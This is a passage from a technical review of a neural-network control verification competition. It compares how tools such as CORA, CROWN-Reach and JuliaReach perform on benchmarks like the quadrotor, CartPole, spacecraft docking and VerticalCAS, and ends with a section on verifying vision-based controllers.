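| Adaptive cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 | – |
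| TORA, sigmoid controller | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.15 | verified, 0.04 |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 | conflicting reports |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
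| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown, 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | unknown, 7.5 | – |
| CartPole | verified for a smaller start set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 problems, all except docking and CartPole. CORA settled 20, plus CartPole for the smaller start set. JuliaReach settled 15 of the 17 that its developers reported. VerticalCAS accounts for eight of the 23 problems, so it weighs heavily in these totals. Results from the three tools that model sample-and-hold never contradicted each other. immrax covered six problems, but its results are for continuous feedback instead of sample-and-hold, which changed the answer for the single pendulum.

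### Large start sets: the quadrotor and the double pendulum

The quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and runs 50 times in five seconds. Three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere in [-0.4, 0.4], and the altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06. A proof must show that the controller narrows the range of possible altitudes from 0.8 to at most 0.12.

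CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long because it had to split the start set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six ranges was a hundredth as wide, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

A plausible explanation is that the tools differ in how much of the link between state and command they preserve on such wide sets, though Sasaki and colleagues don't test this. CORA's polynomial zonotopes probably keep the most, and CROWN-Reach's linear bounds keep less as the set widens. JuliaReach's published algorithm discards the link, so it misses much of how the controller shrinks the set.

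The double pendulum reverses this ranking. It has two links, one balanced on top of the other, with a motor at each joint. All four state variables start in [1, 1.3] and, with the "less robust" controller, must stay in [-1.7, 2] for one second. Gravity pulls the links away from the upright position, so the plant tends to amplify any excess width that the computed command doesn't cancel. CROWN-Reach verified the requirement with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

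CORA reached no conclusion, but it stopped after only 5.6 seconds. On the navigation benchmark it split sets recursively for 412 seconds, and the same approach might have worked here. An "unknown" in the table can therefore reflect the developers' chosen settings as well as the method's limits.

The names of the two controllers are misleading. The "more robust" one violates its requirement, but that requirement is stricter. Its state variables must stay in [-1.5, 1.5], although for only 0.4 seconds. Its control period is also 0.02 seconds instead of 0.05. The results therefore don't show which controller is better.

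### Spacecraft docking

The docking benchmark looks easy. The plant is linear with four state variables, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons and runs once per second for 40 seconds. The requirement is a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the safe region is curved. Sasaki and colleagues say the benchmark remains unsolved because of this nonlinear requirement. A tool that bounds speed and distance separately must treat the highest speed as possible at the smallest distance, even if no trajectory combines them.

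The start set also leaves very little margin below the speed limit. Both position coordinates start in [70, 106] and both velocities in [-0.28, 0.28]. The nearest corner is at distance 99, so the speed limit there is 0.403, while the highest initial speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates each velocity by 0.0052 would make the proof fail at once. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the velocity range, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198.

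Another problem, according to CORA's developers, is that the reachable set "explodes over time" even though simulations look stable. A better way to check the speed limit would not fix that.

### CartPole

In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It reads the state every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run requires 500 network evaluations. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero. Both, along with the pole's angular velocity, must stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10.

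A one-variable model shows how demanding this is. Suppose the loop shrinks the set by 2% per control period, and each exchange between network and plant adds an error of s to its radius. After 400 periods, the initial radius of 0.1 has shrunk to 0.00003, but the added errors have built up to a radius of about s/0.02 = 50s, so a proof requires s to be below about 0.00002.

CORA's proof covers a starting set in which the range of each of the four variables is cut to 40% of its original width, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach stopped after 6.5 seconds without reaching a conclusion.

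GoTube is the only tool to have verified CartPole for the full start set, which it did in 40 seconds in 2024, and its guarantee is statistical. It solves global optimisation problems over the initial states to bound the trajectories at each chosen time, so errors don't pass from one step to the next. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report a confidence level of 90% in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* and caution that comparing GoTube with the other tools may therefore be unfair. GoTube did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

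### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. It works in one-second steps and uses nine small ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. At each step, the current network scores the nine advisories. The one with the best score becomes the next advisory and determines which network is used in the next step.

CORA and JuliaReach couldn't handle this structure as they were, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it. The main difficulty is the switching, as it is with other controllers that choose from a short list, but here each choice also changes which network is used. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible. This works because the start sets are so small, and each verified case took less than half a second.

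The benchmark also lets the pilot choose among several accelerations, but the tools fix this choice in advance. "Middle" always takes the middle value, and "worst" always takes the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The outcomes depend on the initial rate of descent:

| Descent (feet per second) | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
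| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

A simple stopping-distance calculation gives the same pattern if we assume that the networks immediately output the advisory to stop descending. The other aircraft is at least 129 feet below, and the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet, so the pilot has at least 29 feet to level off. At 22.5 feet per second, the stopping distance v²/(2a) is 27 feet with the middle acceleration (9.4 feet per second squared) and 31 feet with the weakest one (8.05).

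A proof for the middle acceleration doesn't cover a pilot who reacts more weakly. Even the "worst" rule may not cover every case, because it uses the worst acceleration one step at a time. Another choice could lead to a different advisory and a closer encounter later.

### Attitude control: a conflict in the report

In the attitude control benchmark, a rigid body with six state variables must avoid an unsafe set for three seconds. The three sample-and-hold tools verified it. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as falsified in their table, but write in the text on immrax that it verified the benchmark.

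*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the same conflict. It also lists attitude control as one of two benchmarks on which immrax's results differ from those of the other tools, which supports the table. But neither report shows a trajectory that enters the unsafe set, although both show one for the single pendulum's violation. The benchmark's description adds to the confusion by stating that the goal is to show that the requirement "does not hold". Until the developers clarify this, it's best not to count the result either way.

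The competition distributes requirements as plain text, so each team must encode them itself. In 2024, CROWN-Reach's developers noted that they computed the command for one TORA controller as 22(f - 0.5), where f is the network's output, while the benchmark's description gave 11f. Two tools could therefore both produce correct results, but for different control loops. A machine-readable format, like the one VNN-COMP uses, would prevent many of these discrepancies, and the organisers have suggested creating one.

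### What has improved since 2019

In 2019 there were five benchmarks, and the three participating tools verified fewer than two each on average. By 2024 there were 12 benchmarks, and the competition has used the same 12 on the same hardware since then, so we can compare the times directly (in seconds):

| Tool and problem | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, quadrotor | 215 | 30 | 33 |
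| CROWN-Reach, quadrotor | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
| JuliaReach, double pendulum | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| JuliaReach, TORA with ReLU | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| JuliaReach, unicycle | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| JuliaReach, attitude control | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

Most of the improvement was in speed. The tools that returned in 2025 settled only one more problem than in 2024, the standard navigation controller, which CORA verified. Outcomes were essentially unchanged in 2026. NNV, which had reported 15 results in 2025, did not take part that year.

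JuliaReach made the largest gains in 2026, after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries. Part of the gain only restored speed lost when changes to the Julia compiler slowed down the old code. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach was 2.9 times as fast as in 2025 but only 1.8 times as fast as in 2024.

The unsolved problems have barely moved. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor and docking only for the same reduced start sets in all three years.

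### Tuning and the choice of benchmarks

Each team in the competition tunes its own tool, which avoids one weakness of comparisons like RINO's, where the developers of one tool also run the others. But the teams know the benchmarks in advance and choose tolerances, polynomial orders and splits for each one. The reported times cover only the final run, not the work of finding those settings. An engineer with a new controller would have to do that work, and might not know whether a failure comes from the settings or from the system.

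In 2024 the organisers proposed an "out of the box" comparison on unseen problems, with no tuning allowed. The next two editions reused the known benchmarks instead. Reusing benchmarks makes it easier to measure progress, but harder to tell whether a better result comes from a better method or from settings tuned to those problems.

The times also depend on how each program uses the hardware. JuliaReach ran its 72 double-pendulum pieces one after another, at about 11 seconds each. Running them in parallel on 64 cores could have brought the total below a minute, faster than CROWN-Reach. CORA runs in MATLAB, which adds overhead on small problems.

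Many of the start sets are also narrow. Each variable's range is only 0.01 wide for attitude control, and the widest range for the unicycle is 0.05. Narrow sets suit methods with small polynomial or linear approximations, while the quadrotor's wide ranges favour CORA. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the agreed selection may benefit some tools more than others and say the aim isn't to rank them.

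### How large a closed loop tools can verify

The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane benchmark's controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Tools can analyse far larger networks outside a control loop, where errors don't build up from one control period to the next.

Outside the competition, researchers have enclosed larger systems under stronger assumptions. DiffReach, for instance, enclosed a six-quadrotor swarm with 72 state variables. As with neural ODEs, results for a learned plant model apply to the physical system only if someone also bounds the model's error.

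Camera-based controllers can be much larger. Cai and colleagues also tested their emergency brake with a transformer controller, again with a generative network in place of the camera. The image generator and controller together had 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, far more than any competition benchmark. Of 10,000 cells, simulations found 3,517 unsafe, and unrolling three steps at a time proved 5,707 safe, leaving 7.8% undecided. The plant, though, had only two state variables and linear equations. Four extra inputs to the image generator, each limited to ±0.01, represented all variation in the surroundings.

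Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove these extra inputs, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. To train it, they cover small patches of real images and measure how much the controller's command changes, then penalise errors most heavily in the pixels that most affect the command. They add a second penalty when the generated image leads to a different command from the real image.

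Tests of the method used a braking system in the driving simulator CARLA and three standard control tasks. Precision was measured by the width of the bounds on the margin by which trajectories meet or miss the requirement. These bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has extra inputs.

The method also chooses where to split the start set. Some pieces contain both safe and unsafe initial states, so no enclosure could prove the whole piece safe or unsafe. The method splits these along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which it estimates from simulations. Other pieces are undecided only because the enclosure is loose, and the method splits these along the state variable that most affects the controller's commands. On a camera-based version of CartPole, this left 8.2% of the start set undecided, compared with 21.9% for halving every variable within the same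 time limit.

At each step, Geng and colleagues compute an interval of commands and pass it to the plant, which discards the link between state and command. They find that most of the remaining excess comes from the vision part, but preserving this link might still help.

Cai and colleagues use the extra inputs to represent changes in weather, lighting and other surroundings. Geng and colleagues argue that these inputs have no physical meaning, so engineers have to set their limits too wide. Removing them gives tighter sets, but the proof then covers only one image per state. With or without them, the proof applies to the loop with generated images. Extending it to the real camera requires a guaranteed bound on how much the controller's commands differ between real and generated images, which a small average error on test images doesn't provide.

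Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes full verification with high-dimensional observations as computationally intractable. It combines reachability analysis with a generative model to give partly probabilistic guarantees, and uses them to train controllers. In tests on simulated aircraft landing and on simulated and physical lane following, these controllers were considerably safer than those from earlier methods for safe vision-based control.
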